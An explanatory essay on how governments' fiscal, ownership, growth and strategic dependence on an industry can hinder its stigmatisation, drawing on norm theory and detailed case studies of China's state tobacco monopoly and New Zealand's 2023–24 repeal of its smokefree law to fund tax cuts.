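# Government dependence on an industry as a barrier to stigma: tobacco, oil and frontier AI

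## How governments come to depend on an industry and how that can prevent stigma

Governments tax, own, promote and buy from industries that some of their citizens want the public to condemn. Tobacco, alcohol and oil are familiar examples. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors, is a newer one. Campaigners against such an industry have to persuade a public whose government benefits from the industry's good reputation. Political scientists disagree about how much of an obstacle this is.

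Cigarette taxes are a small-scale example of how a government can come to depend on an industry. Suppose two countries charge the same tax on a packet. One government chose the rate to discourage smoking. A writer quoted in First Things' *State and Market* described this use, observing that the state taxes "not simply to raise revenue but to curb some industries, like tobacco". If sales fall, the health minister can say the tax has worked. The other government uses the money to pay teachers, so a campaign that makes people ashamed of smoking would leave the finance minister to find their wages elsewhere. Most governments are somewhere between the two, and one that introduced the tax to deter smoking can come to depend on the revenue without changing the law, just by getting used to the money.

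### Stigma, regulation and bans

Stigma is a settled public judgement that an industry, product or practice is disreputable, so that associating with it harms people or institutions socially or politically. For example, a politician may return the industry's donation, or a pension fund may sell its shares and publicize the sale. Stigma results from delegitimization, the process by which an industry, product or practice loses public acceptance. This process can stall when some of the public is disgusted but many people keep buying.

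Regulation and bans are both different from stigma. Governments regulate dairies and lifts closely, but nobody thinks less of a person for working at a dairy. A ban makes conduct unlawful, but people may still think it harmless and do it in private. Conduct can also be stigmatised without being banned. Adults can lawfully buy cigarettes in almost every country, including those where smokers apologise for lighting up.

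Fergus Green's *Anti-Fossil Fuel Norms*, written soon after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, makes the same distinction between moral norms and policies for coal, oil and gas. Norms, such as the slogan "leave it in the ground" or the expectation that investors will sell their coal shares, work by mobilising people politically. Policies such as production bans, quotas, taxes and subsidy cuts work through incentives that a state can enforce. Green expects the norms to prepare the way for the policies. His later article, *The logic of fossil fuel bans* (2018), notes that national bans on fossil fuel activities had been taboo until recently but were becoming more common, and traces their appeal to ideas about what it is appropriate for a state to do. A ban can therefore be a sign of stigma, but it is weak evidence on its own, since a government may ban a product to save foreign currency or to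 please a competing industry.

Campaigners also have to choose whether to condemn a whole industry (every company that extracts fossil fuels), a product (coal) or one practice (opening new coal mines, or lending money for coal plants abroad). Government dependence is less of a barrier when the target is narrow, because less of the government's money is usually at risk. Green gives the example of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, whose 34 members agreed to stop subsidising exports of coal-plant technology, with an exception for the most efficient type of plant. None of them had to close a power station at home to comply. Kathryn Sikkink (2023), in *How International Relations Theory on Norm Cascades Can Inform the Politics of Climate Change*, similarly reports that campaigners have persuaded international financial institutions to end their support for coal plants, while many countries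 go on building them domestically. With AI, campaigners could condemn the companies, a product such as companion chatbots, or the attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

### Four channels of dependence

Revenue dependence is a government budget's reliance on taxes, levies, dividends or profits from one industry. The tax is often an excise on a particular good, such as cigarettes, alcohol or fuel, which is cheap to collect because only a few factories and importers pay it. Ministers include the expected receipts in next year's budget, so a campaign that cut sales would leave a gap they would have to fill. This gives them a reason not to start one. They can deny the health ministry money for advertisements and release statistics on deaths on a Friday afternoon, when few people will notice, without ever defending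 the industry. This matters because the public usually needs someone it trusts to confirm a harm, and without the health ministry's support, campaigners are only one side in a dispute with a company. If the health ministry does propose a measure, the finance ministry can object in cabinet that the measure is unfunded, which may end the proposal. The budget argument is seldom as public as it was in New Zealand, where a government repealed a smoking ban and used the revenue to help pay for tax cuts.

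A government that owns a company, as China's owns its cigarette maker, receives profits as well as taxes, appoints the managers and is responsible for the workforce. An accusation against the company is therefore also an accusation against the government. Officials who would have ignored criticism of a private firm have to respond, and they are likely to defend the product as ordinary, traditional or useful. Ownership may also put the people who write the health rules in the same organization as the people who sell the goods. But it also makes an industry easier to give up once the government wants to, because a government can order its own company to shrink without compensating or persuading anyone.

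A government is growth-dependent on an industry when its economic record, and so its popularity, relies on the industry's investment, jobs or share prices. This can happen even if the industry contributes no tax revenue. If a minister criticises the industry, investors may put off building a factory, unemployment may rise in the towns that expected it, and voters may blame the minister. Ministers can foresee this, so they tend to avoid criticism and attend factory openings instead. Each speech they give in praise of the jobs makes a later change of mind more embarrassing. In *Structural conditions affecting the spread of AFFNs* (anti-fossil fuel norms), Green describes the same reasoning in Chinese climate diplomacy. Between about 2000 and 2013, Chinese leaders believed that rising fossil fuel use would sustain the country's growth for decades, which contributed to their refusal of binding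 limits on emissions.

Strategic value is what an industry contributes to a state's military power or to the security of its essential supplies. Unlike the other channels, it lets officials argue that a rival will carry on regardless. If disgust with a dangerous technology spreads in only one country, that country's engineers leave the field while the rival's stay, so the danger remains and the balance of power shifts toward the rival. An official can therefore concede every harm the campaigners allege and still oppose them. Officials in the rival country can make the same argument. A government also cannot make up for the loss of a weapon or a fuel supply with a new tax, as it can for lost excise.

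All four channels affect officials first. Whether they also affect public opinion is a separate question, and people often confuse the two. A government may refuse to regulate an industry that its citizens already despise. In a country with a free press, doctors, journalists and foreign scientists can give the public many of the warnings that a ministry doesn't. Where the state controls the press and restricts associations, its silence has a much greater effect on public opinion, and Green lists narrow political space for civil society among the possible limits of his own argument.

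### The net fiscal stake

The sum an industry pays in tax is a poor measure of how much a government needs it. A better one is the net fiscal stake: the revenue an industry yields, minus the public costs it causes and the revenue that could be raised elsewhere. Write R for the revenue, C for the public costs and A for the alternative revenue:

Net fiscal stake = R − C − A

Suppose a government has a budget of 100, of which the industry pays 7. The industry's products cause public costs of 3, mostly hospital care, and the government could raise 2 from sources it does not currently tax. The stake is 7 − 3 − 2 = 2, so losing the industry altogether would leave the budget 2 per cent short.

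Governments often act as if they stood to lose the whole 7, partly because the revenue arrives long before the costs. The tax on a cigarette comes in within weeks and the lung disease perhaps twenty years later. If the treasury discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year, a cost of 3 that falls due in twenty years counts as about 1.1 today, which raises the stake from 2 to about 3.9. A minister who expects to be gone in four years may ignore the cost entirely, which raises the stake to 5. The alternative revenue of 2 depends on a parliament voting for a new tax, which the people who would pay it will fight. If the minister leaves out that revenue as well, the stake is 7.

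The division of labour among ministries has a similar effect. The finance ministry collects the 7, and the health ministry pays the 3 from a budget that does not separate smokers' hospital care from other patients'. No department's accounts show the 2 that is really at stake. A finance official who fights for the full 7 may be doing the job well by that ministry's standards.

The measure omits growth, strategic value, and suffering that never appears in public accounts. Its inputs are also open to dispute. For example, a treasury that counts the pensions it saves when smokers die early will calculate a smaller C and a larger stake. The formula does show the importance of revenue replacement, a new source of public money that lets a government give up the old one. Revenue replacement raises A, which can reduce the stake to zero even while the industry pays as much as before.

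### Why dependence might prevent stigma

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known reason to expect a barrier in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". The political theorist Colin Farrelly sets out the argument in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007). In a market economy, a government cannot order people to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. A reform that makes investment less attractive is therefore punished by unemployment or a sluggish economy, without anyone having to organise or even intend the punishment. Farrelly's example is doubling the minimum wage overnight. Many voters might like the idea, but no party does it because the job losses and capital flight would outweigh the benefit.

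Lindblom had earlier believed that if any group grew too powerful, another would emerge to balance it. According to an essay from Social Science Works, he gave up this view because corporations have more money, knowledge and connections than other interest groups, and because governments listen readily to their representatives. Governments do so because they depend on the private sector for public legitimacy and fall when unemployment is high. Hans Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees what Lindblom called the "privileged position of business" in the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

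This is the growth channel stated as a general law, and it explains why a government may protect an industry that pays little tax and never lobbies. It explains less about stigma, because the punishment falls on governments that adopt reforms, and a citizen can come to think badly of an industry without being punished. On Farrelly's reading of Lindblom, the market represses reform without completely stopping it, and a society can still push reforms through when the benefits outweigh the punishment. The severity of the punishment depends on whether the industry can leave the country and whether other employers would hire its workers, and both vary a great deal from case to case.

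The older arguments for the revenue and strategic channels come from historical work on the state. Margaret Levi, in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), treated rulers as trying to raise as much revenue as they can, within limits set by other people's bargaining power, the cost of collection and the rulers' own impatience. Charles Tilly traced the growth of European states to war. Rulers who needed money for armies had to bargain with those who had it, and gave them protection in return. Together, these accounts, in which public morals play little part, suggest that a government will protect an industry that is easy to tax and hard to replace, will protect it more firmly when at war or expecting one, and will stop when it finds a better source of revenue.

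### Why norms might win anyway

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink put morals at the centre of their account. A norm, as Sikkink defines it, is a shared understanding about appropriate behaviour, and in 1998 they proposed that successful norms follow a life cycle. In the first stage, which is slow, committed people called norm entrepreneurs describe an issue persuasively, build coalitions and force it onto the agenda. If enough states come round, others may then adopt the norm quickly in a cascade, out of concern for legitimacy, reputation and esteem as well as material gain. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink guessed that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that these must include certain "critical states", because of their moral standing or their importance to the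 issue. Dependence on an industry can hold a norm back at this point, because the states most important to an issue will often be those with the largest industry to lose.

Sikkink's best evidence that a state can act against its economic interest is Britain's abolition of slavery. In the early nineteenth century, a political group called the Saints made antislavery a condition of joining the governing coalition. Their partners wanted a majority, so they agreed. Britain abolished slavery and then used its navy to enforce abolition on others. The case suggests that a country can give up a profitable practice even when most of its politicians don't care much about the issue, if a minority cares a great deal and the government needs that minority's votes.

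Green applies the theory to fossil fuels. He thinks campaigners will do better against coal than against "greenhouse gas emissions", because people can see coal, its smoke harms those who live nearby, and 90 identifiable companies have produced nearly two-thirds of cumulative emissions. *Anti-Fossil Fuel Norms* acknowledges that governments' "carbon entanglement" makes politicians reluctant even to endorse measures that would raise fuel and electricity prices. Green replies that every serious climate policy faces this obstacle, and that a moral campaign at least recruits people who can push back. His reply shows that norms may be worth trying, but not that they will overcome the entanglement, and the record so far is mixed. *COP26 and the dynamics of anti‐fossil fuel norms* (van Asselt and Green, 2023) reports that fossil fuels stayed largely outside the focus of the UN climate regime until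 the Glasgow conference of 2021, where they featured prominently. *Fuelling injustice?* (Nazareth, Shawoo and colleagues, 2024) finds that the norms are increasingly institutionalized but still contested and not yet widely accepted. Sikkink herself concedes that the United States, China and India "have not yet proven vulnerable".

Military value may protect less against stigma than it seems to. Petrova studied the 1997 treaty against land mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. She found that norms stigmatizing both weapons spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed the treaties. She argues that a norm can even begin to spread because great powers oppose it.

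*What Drives Norm Success?* (Blondeel, Colgan and Van de Graaf, 2019) takes a position between the two camps. It argues that a norm does best when it also solves a problem that officials already have, and its main case is the campaign against fossil fuel subsidies. In the 1980s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund pressed for subsidy cuts on economic grounds alone, and few governments made them. A World Bank study added the climate argument in 1992, but the G7 countries had no pressing budget problems at the time, and their leaders left the subject out of their 1994 communiqué. The campaign made progress from the late 1990s, once environmental groups and economic officials were asking for the same thing. This is consistent with the net fiscal stake, because a subsidy costs the treasury money. The finance ministry, which blocks campaigns against a taxed product, therefore has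 reason to join a campaign against a subsidised one.

### What evidence would count

Blondeel and colleagues distinguish between whether those a norm addresses accept it in treaties, communiqués and declarations, and whether they change their behaviour. A government that depends on an industry may well accept the norm without changing what it does. Investors who keep their fossil fuel shares now feel obliged to explain why, which Blondeel and colleagues take as a sign that the norm exists. By the same reasoning, a finance minister who says "we regret that we still need this money" has conceded more to the campaigners than one who sees nothing to explain.

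A correlation between high revenue and weak stigma would not be enough to show that dependence prevents stigma. Causation could run the other way, because where few people disapprove of smoking, more people smoke and the state collects more tax. Timing is better evidence. The barrier theory is more likely to be right if campaigns with good evidence of harm fail while the government's stake is large and succeed soon after it gains a new source of revenue, or if cabinet papers show the finance ministry blocking the health ministry. The norm theory is more likely to be right if a government gives up money that it still needs and has not replaced, or if public disgust deepens while the government is still defending the industry.

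Norm theory is the harder of the two to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed campaign needs more time. Sikkink estimates that antislavery took more than a hundred years and women's suffrage fifty, and she admits that theorists still lack a fully persuasive account of when cascades happen. In an industry that changes as fast as AI, a fifty-year delay would be hard to distinguish from a barrier.

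## China: a government that owns its cigarette maker

China's government makes nearly all the cigarettes its citizens smoke. It also sets the price, collects the tax and decides how strongly to warn people against smoking. China should therefore be one of the likeliest places for a government's dependence on an industry to protect that industry from public condemnation.

### One organization with two names

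The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration officially regulates tobacco, and the China National Tobacco Corporation, usually known as China Tobacco, makes and sells it. But the two are "effectively the same organization", according to *Trends in Disease Burden Attributable to Tobacco in China, 1990–2017*. China Tobacco had 96 per cent of the Chinese cigarette market in 2022, according to The Examination, a news organization that investigates global health.

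The monopoly controls prices more tightly than an ordinary company or tax office could. *Early assessment of China's 2015 tobacco tax increase* (Goodchild and Zheng, 2018) explains that the monopoly sets profit margins for factories, wholesalers and independent shopkeepers. When the government raises the tobacco tax, the monopoly therefore decides how much of the increase smokers pay and how much comes out of the industry's profits. It also keeps very cheap brands on sale, which encourages smoking among poor people and new smokers.

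It also regulates rival products. In 2022 it took over regulation of e-cigarettes, limited where shops could sell them and banned flavours. National Law Review's *China State Tobacco Monopoly Administration Expands Oversight to Nicotine Pouches* (2026) reports that it brought nicotine pouches and other smokeless products under the same system in January 2026. These rules may well keep some teenagers off nicotine, but they also restrict the products most likely to draw smokers away from cigarettes.

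The monopoly also influences health policy. China ratified the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in 2005. The Examination found that public health agencies hold one of the eight seats on the committee that sets tobacco control policy, while the monopoly and its parent ministry hold two. Four China Tobacco executives joined the national delegation to a treaty meeting in 2021. In the official Chinese translation of the treaty, "shall" becomes "should" at least 68 times. Company executives later wrote a book celebrating their changes to the treaty.

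Around 2017 the state tobacco monopoly blocked a national ban on indoor smoking, leaving the matter to local governments, according to a May 2026 New York Times article that World Trade Scanner reprinted as *China Smoking Habit Fuels Government Revenue*. Chinese cigarette packets carry a one-line warning beside pictures of pandas or the Gate of Heavenly Peace.

### How much of the budget comes from tobacco

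Ma reports in *China has the world's largest smoking population. Is it harming the economy?*, using the monopoly's own data, that the industry's profit and tax together came to more than 1.65 trillion yuan (about $244 billion) in 2025, up 3.5 per cent from the year before. The Times article puts this at about 7 per cent of national government revenue and compares it with defence spending of 1.78 trillion yuan.

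Tobacco's share of government revenue depends on which revenue is counted. The finance ministry's (财政部) annual budget report, *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026), put revenue in the general public budget at 21.60 trillion yuan. Tobacco's 1.65 trillion is 7.6 per cent of that. It is 9.4 per cent of tax revenue, but less than 6 per cent of a wider total that includes land sales and the profits of state companies. The general public budget is the most useful denominator, because it receives the taxes on cigarettes and pays for most ordinary public services.

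Some of the 1.65 trillion never reaches that budget, because China Tobacco keeps part of its profit. In 2025, all the companies owned by the central government together handed over only 0.39 trillion yuan in profits. The tax can be estimated separately from China's domestic excise, called consumption tax, which raised 1.69 trillion yuan. *消费税改革加速推进 地方财政与消费股迎新机遇* (中财网, 2026) puts tobacco's share at nearly half, or roughly 0.84 trillion. Goodchild and Zheng found that excise made up about 62 per cent of all cigarette taxes in 2016. If that is still true, cigarette taxes now bring in about 1.36 trillion yuan, or 6.3 per cent of general revenue. Accounting for cuts to value added tax since 2016 would lower this estimate a little, while including the company's income tax and the profits it hands over would raise it.

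The government can also use the profits that China Tobacco keeps. In 2025 the monopoly put more than $1 billion into one of China's biggest banks. It is also a major backer of a $100 billion semiconductor fund, so cigarettes, which have no strategic value of their own, help pay for a strategic industry.

Some cities depend on tobacco far more than China as a whole does. The Times article reports that tobacco taxes made up more than half the city budget in 2024 in Kunming, the capital of Yunnan, a major tobacco province in the south-west. In Changde, in Hunan province, they provided 20 per cent of tax revenue in 2022. Excise goes to the central government, so the Kunming figure may include money the city collects for Beijing. But local governments receive surcharges on excise and value added tax, and these are large wherever there is a cigarette factory.

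In *提高烟草税 如何影响青少年控烟效果*, the China Youth Daily reporter 刘 (2026) interviewed Huo Zhiyuan, a tax specialist who thinks tobacco excise should stay with the central government. He argues that if local governments received it, they would want to sell more cigarettes while health policy required them to sell fewer. The finance ministry plans to collect some excises later in the supply chain, and analysts expect local governments to receive part of any additional revenue. If the change covers tobacco, many more cities could face a problem like Kunming's.

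### Sales and the 2015 tax rise

Chinese cigarette consumption rose by 39 per cent between 2003 and 2023, while consumption in the rest of the world fell by about 26 per cent. NDTV reports that China now accounts for 47.2 per cent of the world total. China's increase came in the earlier part of that period. *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption* gives sales of 76.9 billion packs in 2000 and 127.5 billion in 2014. The recent figure of 2.44 trillion cigarettes a year, or about 122 billion packs, is still slightly below the 2014 level. The smoking rate among people aged 15 and over also fell, from 28.1 per cent in 2010 to 23.2 per cent in 2024.

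Sales stopped growing around May 2015, when the government raised the wholesale tax on cigarettes from 5 to 11 per cent of the price and added a fixed charge of 0.10 yuan a pack. After the previous tax rise, in 2009, the monopoly had left cigarette prices unchanged, so smokers had no new reason to quit. This time it raised all wholesale prices by 6 per cent, enough to pass on the increase in the percentage tax. The wholesale side of the industry absorbed the fixed charge, which comes to nearly 12 billion yuan a year on 117 billion packs.

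Goodchild and Zheng compared the market before and after:

| | 2014 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average retail price (yuan per pack) | 11.6 | 12.8 | +11% |
| Cheapest class of brands (yuan per pack) | 2.5 | 3.0 | +20% |
| Tax as a share of retail price | 51.7% | 55.7% | +4 points |
| Sales (billion packs) | 127 | 117 | −8% |
| Cigarette tax revenue (billion yuan) | 740 | 842 | +14% |

These were the first annual falls in sales since 2001. The decline cannot be attributed to the tax alone, because Beijing and several other cities banned smoking in public places over the same period, the economy was slowing, and a campaign against official extravagance was still discouraging expensive gifts. The average price rose by about 7 per cent after inflation, partly because smokers were buying more expensive brands.

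Even so, China's weak tobacco policy is hard to explain by revenue alone. After the tax increase, the treasury collected an extra 101 billion yuan while people smoked less. Goodchild and Zheng cite studies in which a 10 per cent price rise cuts Chinese consumption by about 5 per cent, so a further increase would probably have raised revenue again. A finance ministry that cared only about revenue would have raised the tax again, but the government has not done so. The monopoly had more to lose, because it wants to sell cigarettes and has to pay part of any new tax out of its own margins.

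### Whether tobacco costs China more than it yields

In 2026 Zheng Rong, Goodchild's co-author and a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, presented a broader calculation by her team, which compared what smoking costs the Chinese economy with the industry's taxes and profits. Caixin's *China Urged to Raise Tobacco Taxes as Health Costs Outpace Industry Revenue* (2026) lists the costs as health care, medical insurance payouts, and work lost to illness and early death. They rose from 1.4 trillion yuan in 2012 to 2.43 trillion in 2020, and averaged 2.29 per cent of GDP. The 2.43 trillion was 1.6 times the industry's taxes and profits of 1.52 trillion. Zheng says this disproves the old claim that tobacco is good for the economy.

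Smoking may cost China more than the state earns from tobacco, but that doesn't show that tobacco loses the government money, because the receipts go to the state while the costs fall on the whole society. When a smoker dies at 55, for example, the family loses a wage and the treasury loses only the tax on it. By Zheng's figures, the state would lose money only if public budgets bore more than about 63 per cent of the costs.

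Zheng's figure for 2020, 1.52 trillion yuan, is also higher than the official figure for 2022. The Examination, citing the state news agency, gives the industry's profits and taxes that year as $213 billion, or roughly 1.4 trillion yuan. Zheng's figure may belong to a later year or cover more than the official one. She is a vice-president of the Beijing Tobacco Control Association, which co-hosted the briefing where she gave the numbers.

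Other estimates vary with the method. The Tobacco Atlas, an online reference cited in Exame's *Chineses fumam quase metade dos cigarros do mundo* (2026), puts the cost of treatment and lost productivity at about $300 billion a year, close to Zheng's figure. But *控烟公共政策的潜在收益评估* (行 and 田, 2020), by two economists at Zheng's university, uses data from Chinese cities to estimate the effect of cigarette sales on cancer, and puts the additional net economic loss from smoking at just over 0.1 trillion yuan a year.

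Zheng's costs can still help to estimate the net fiscal stake, which is what the industry yields minus public costs and alternative revenue. For 2025, the yield is at most 1.65 trillion yuan. *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), from the statistics bureau (国家统计局), puts GDP at 140 trillion yuan. Health spending is a little under 7 per cent of GDP, and Goodchild and Zheng attribute about 3 per cent of it to smoking, so the medical cost to public funds is at most about 0.3 trillion. At 2.29 per cent of GDP, Zheng's total cost would now be 3.2 trillion. Subtracting the medical cost leaves about 2.9 trillion, mostly lost work. General revenue is about 15 per cent of GDP, so the treasury loses roughly 0.45 trillion in tax on that work. Smokers spent about 1.5 trillion yuan on cigarettes in 2016, and if they quit and spent that sum on other things, ordinary value added tax on it would be nearly 0.2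 trillion.

Net fiscal stake ≈ 1.65 − (0.3 + 0.45) − 0.2 = 0.7 trillion yuan

That is about 3 per cent of general revenue, less than half the headline share. This crude estimate leaves out the pensions the state saves when smokers die early, which would raise the stake, and any new tax the government might introduce, which would lower it. But a central government could replace 3 per cent of its revenue over several years, while Kunming would find it much harder to replace half its budget.

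### Whether ownership is to blame

Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under non-binding guidelines adopted in 2008, governments should treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other tobacco company, give it no privileges and keep its executives out of treaty delegations. The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025) counts at least 17 countries with stakes in tobacco companies, nearly all of them parties to the treaty.

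*Behind a smokescreen* (Malan, 2020) argues that the rule contradicts itself, because a government that owns a cigarette company has a vested interest in tobacco and could comply fully only by selling the company. Malan teaches business ethics at Trinity College Dublin, and his article summarises a report commissioned by the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The cigarette company Philip Morris International funds the foundation, which describes itself as independent. The logic of Malan's argument doesn't depend on who funded it, but the funding is a reason for more caution about two of his other points. He complains that a 2019 World Health Organization report refers more than 20 times to listed companies such as Philip Morris and never mentions China's state-owned one. He also suggests that governments steer their companies towards "reduced harm products", a market in which Philip Morris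 competes.

Thailand's experience suggests that state ownership is not the main cause of weak tobacco control. Thailand also has a state cigarette company, with current and former officials on its board. But it keeps the company off the committee that sets tobacco policy, and it has raised taxes and required plain packaging and graphic warnings. The company's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022.

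Japan's finance ministry must by law keep at least a third of Japan Tobacco's shares. Murphy and Crossley (2019), in *Smoking cessation*, report that the company contributed over 864 billion yen in tobacco taxes in the 2018 fiscal year, and calculate that the state's shares earned it about 100 billion yen in dividends. If Japan sold every share, it would still collect the taxes, which are most of this income and most of its financial reason to protect smoking. Owning the shares may still affect how officials behave. Japan's foreign ministry has complained about higher tobacco taxes in Bangladesh, which hurt Japan Tobacco's business there.

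Ethiopia did sell its tobacco monopoly. Japan Tobacco's international arm bought 40 per cent in 2016 and another 30 per cent in 2017, for $944 million in all. The country had signed the treaty in 2004 but took about ten years to ratify it, and *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists state ownership among the reasons for the delay. In 2019, after the sale, parliament unanimously passed one of the most comprehensive tobacco laws in Africa. So far, the government seems to have regulated more freely once it no longer owned the company.

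Hirpa, Ralston and colleagues (2022), in *'They have a right to participate as a stakeholder'*, interviewed 21 people involved in Ethiopian tobacco policy, most of them officials, and found that the government's old relationship with the tobacco company had continued after the company was sold. The customs service had signed an agreement with the company to fight smuggling, and customs officials spoke of a "mutual interest". A food and drug official said cabinet ministers had cited the government's agreements with the company when pressuring regulators. The new law omitted the guidelines against partnerships and preferential treatment. Cigarette sales rose steadily after privatization.

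In the 1990s, several former Soviet countries privatized their tobacco monopolies without effective tobacco laws. Smoking boomed because the new owners were better at selling cigarettes.

Hogg, Hill and Collin (2015), in *State-ownership of tobacco industry*, sort the arguments about state ownership into three positions. The "intrinsic conflict" view is that a government that owns a tobacco company can never put health first. The "institutionally-mediated conflict" view is that the outcome depends on how the government organizes itself, which they illustrate by contrasting China with Thailand. The "interest alignment" view is that a government could order its company to pursue a different goal, such as reducing smoking. They recommend legally separating tobacco control from oversight of the company rather than privatizing it, and think that a company with new goals could help end smoking.

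State alcohol monopolies in Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden are a partial precedent for using a monopoly to reduce consumption. They have helped to keep drinking below the European Union average by limiting shops, opening hours and discounts. This approach is mostly untested for tobacco, but China's monopoly already has the power to try it. In 2015 it raised the wholesale price of every brand in the country with one announcement, which no health ministry facing several private companies could do. Its managers, however, have no reason to use that power to reduce their own sales.

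### Disapproval without official help

Officials in China once seemed ready to lead a campaign against smoking. In 2012 Xi Jinping, then vice-president, promised to do something about tobacco, according to a former head of the Gates Foundation's China office, and his wife appeared at an anti-smoking event. After he took power, the central government told officials not to smoke in public venues. The effort weakened after 2015, and the government's income from tobacco may not be the only reason. That year the government began a crackdown on foreign charities, which had paid for much of the campaigning.

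Young people, especially women, have since started campaigns of their own. The Times article describes a 23-year-old influencer who encourages her followers to confront smokers in public and report them, and a comedian who won praise from health agencies for mocking inconsiderate smokers. In April 2026 a man in Shenzhen threw a plastic bottle at a woman who had asked him to put out his cigarette at a bus stop. According to Ma, the incident led to growing calls from young people for stricter rules. When the tobacco bureau in the city of Xinyu tried to limit smoke-free schools to the elementary and middle levels, a public uproar helped defeat the attempt.

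So the government's dependence on tobacco has not stopped Chinese people from disapproving of smoking, but it may have affected whom they blame. Criticising a rude smoker is much safer than criticising a state-owned company. These campaigns mostly target people who smoke in public and the officials who fail to fine them, and focus much less on the company that sold the cigarettes.

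## New Zealand: a smoking ban repealed to pay for tax cuts

New Zealand's government does not own a cigarette company, so its main financial interest in smoking is tobacco tax. In December 2022 a Labour government passed a law intended to end nearly all smoking. Fourteen months later a new coalition repealed it, before any of its three main measures took effect, and the finance minister said tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. Governments rarely admit that motive so openly, though it was probably not the only one.

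### What the 2022 law would have done

From July 2024 the law would have cut the number of shops selling tobacco from about 6,000 to 600 or fewer. From April 2025 it would have limited nicotine to 0.8 milligrams per gram of tobacco, almost 95 per cent below the usual level and too little to keep most smokers addicted. From January 2027 it would have permanently banned sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, in effect raising the minimum age by a year every year.

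Most of the law's health benefit would have come from the nicotine limit, not the generational ban that made it famous. The Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2021) estimated the benefit in health-adjusted life years, which count a year of illness as less than a full year. Over the lifetimes of New Zealanders alive in 2020, officials expected the nicotine limit alone to add 550,000 such years, the generational ban 125,000 and the cut in shops selling tobacco about 80,000. The whole package, with an advertising campaign, would add 580,000, which is less than the sum of the parts because many of the same smokers would benefit from each measure. Officials also expected NZ$5.25 billion in health care savings and NZ$5.88 billion in extra income from people well enough to work.

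They warned that these figures came from preliminary modelling and that most of the measures were largely untried. Smoking has also fallen faster than they projected. They expected 8.1 per cent of non-Māori adults to still smoke daily in 2025 without a new law, but the rate for the whole population was already 6.8 per cent in 2022/23. With fewer smokers left to help, the law would probably have saved fewer lives than they estimated. *Smoked Tobacco Amendment Act Review* (2023), by the consultancies TDB Advisory and Infometrics, projected that New Zealand would reach its target of 5 per cent by 2026 without the law. But the official target was below 5 per cent in every ethnic group, and 17.1 per cent of Māori still smoked daily.

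### Why excise both deters smoking and creates dependence

Suppose a packet of cigarettes costs $30, of which $20 is tax, and the government adds another $3 in tax, raising the price by 10 per cent. If sales fall by 5 per cent, a shop that sold 100 packets now sells 95, and the tax collected on them rises from $2,000 to $2,185. People smoke less and the treasury collects more, so the increase suits both the health minister and the finance minister.

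They start to disagree once the extra $185 is in the budget, because any other measure that reduces smoking will also reduce the finance minister's revenue. If sales then fall by 8 per cent a year and the tax stays the same, receipts drop to about $1,850 after two years, less than before the increase. The government can raise the tax again, but fewer smokers are left to pay it, and poor people who can't quit bear the heaviest burden.

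A government's dependence on tobacco revenue usually shrinks as smoking falls, because tobacco receipts decline while other taxes grow with the economy. New Zealand raised its tobacco excise by 10 per cent a year for a decade, ending in 2020. Receipts fell from NZ$1.98 billion in 2018/19 to NZ$1.67 billion in 2022/23. *Who pays the price for New Zealand's tobacco backflip?* (Ait Ouakrim, Howe and colleagues, 2024) puts the 2022/23 receipts at 1.5 per cent of all tax revenue, a much smaller share than China's tobacco monopoly provides.

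The law put only part of the government's tobacco revenue at risk. When Casey Costello, the associate health minister, asked Cabinet to approve the repeal, she cited an early Treasury estimate that it might add NZ$1.5 billion to tax revenue over the four years to June 2028 (Ministry of Health, *Options to repeal amendments to the Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Act*, 2024). That is about NZ$375 million a year, or a third of 1 per cent of total tax revenue. Even with the repeal, the Treasury expected tobacco receipts to keep falling.

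Over a longer period, the law would still have cost the government money. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, published modelling in which the law left citizens NZ$46 billion better off by 2050 and the government NZ$17 billion worse off, because the government would collect less excise and pay pensions for longer. The 2021 impact statement had predicted that health savings and extra income would far exceed the lost excise, but most of the extra income would have gone to workers, and the health savings would have come slowly. Public health experts estimated those savings at NZ$1.3 billion over 20 years, less than the excise the Treasury expected to lose in four years.

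### The coalition talks and the repeal

National, the centre-right party that won the most votes in the October 2023 election, had promised income tax cuts and planned to partly fund them with a tax on foreign house buyers. It needed the support of two smaller parties, the libertarian ACT and the populist New Zealand First. New Zealand First rejected the foreign-buyer tax, which left a funding gap that the NZ Herald put at NZ$740 million a year.

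The coalition agreements, published on 24 November, promised to repeal all three measures. The next day an interviewer asked Nicola Willis, the incoming finance minister, how she would fill the gap. In Newshub's *Nicola Willis admits scrapping smokefree laws will help fund tax cuts* (2023), she listed a smaller tax package in later years, unallocated spending, more tax audits and the smokefree changes, which she put at "about $1 billion". She also said both smaller parties had been "insistent" on the repeal.

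The repeal was in New Zealand First's manifesto and ACT's fiscal plan before the coalition talks began, although, according to the Gisborne Herald, none of the three coalition parties had campaigned on it publicly. ACT's plan followed a Treasury update, published a month before the election, that lowered the forecast of tobacco revenue to account for the new law. Any party that promised to repeal the law could therefore count the difference as new money. Reversing the nicotine limit alone was worth about NZ$1 billion over four years.

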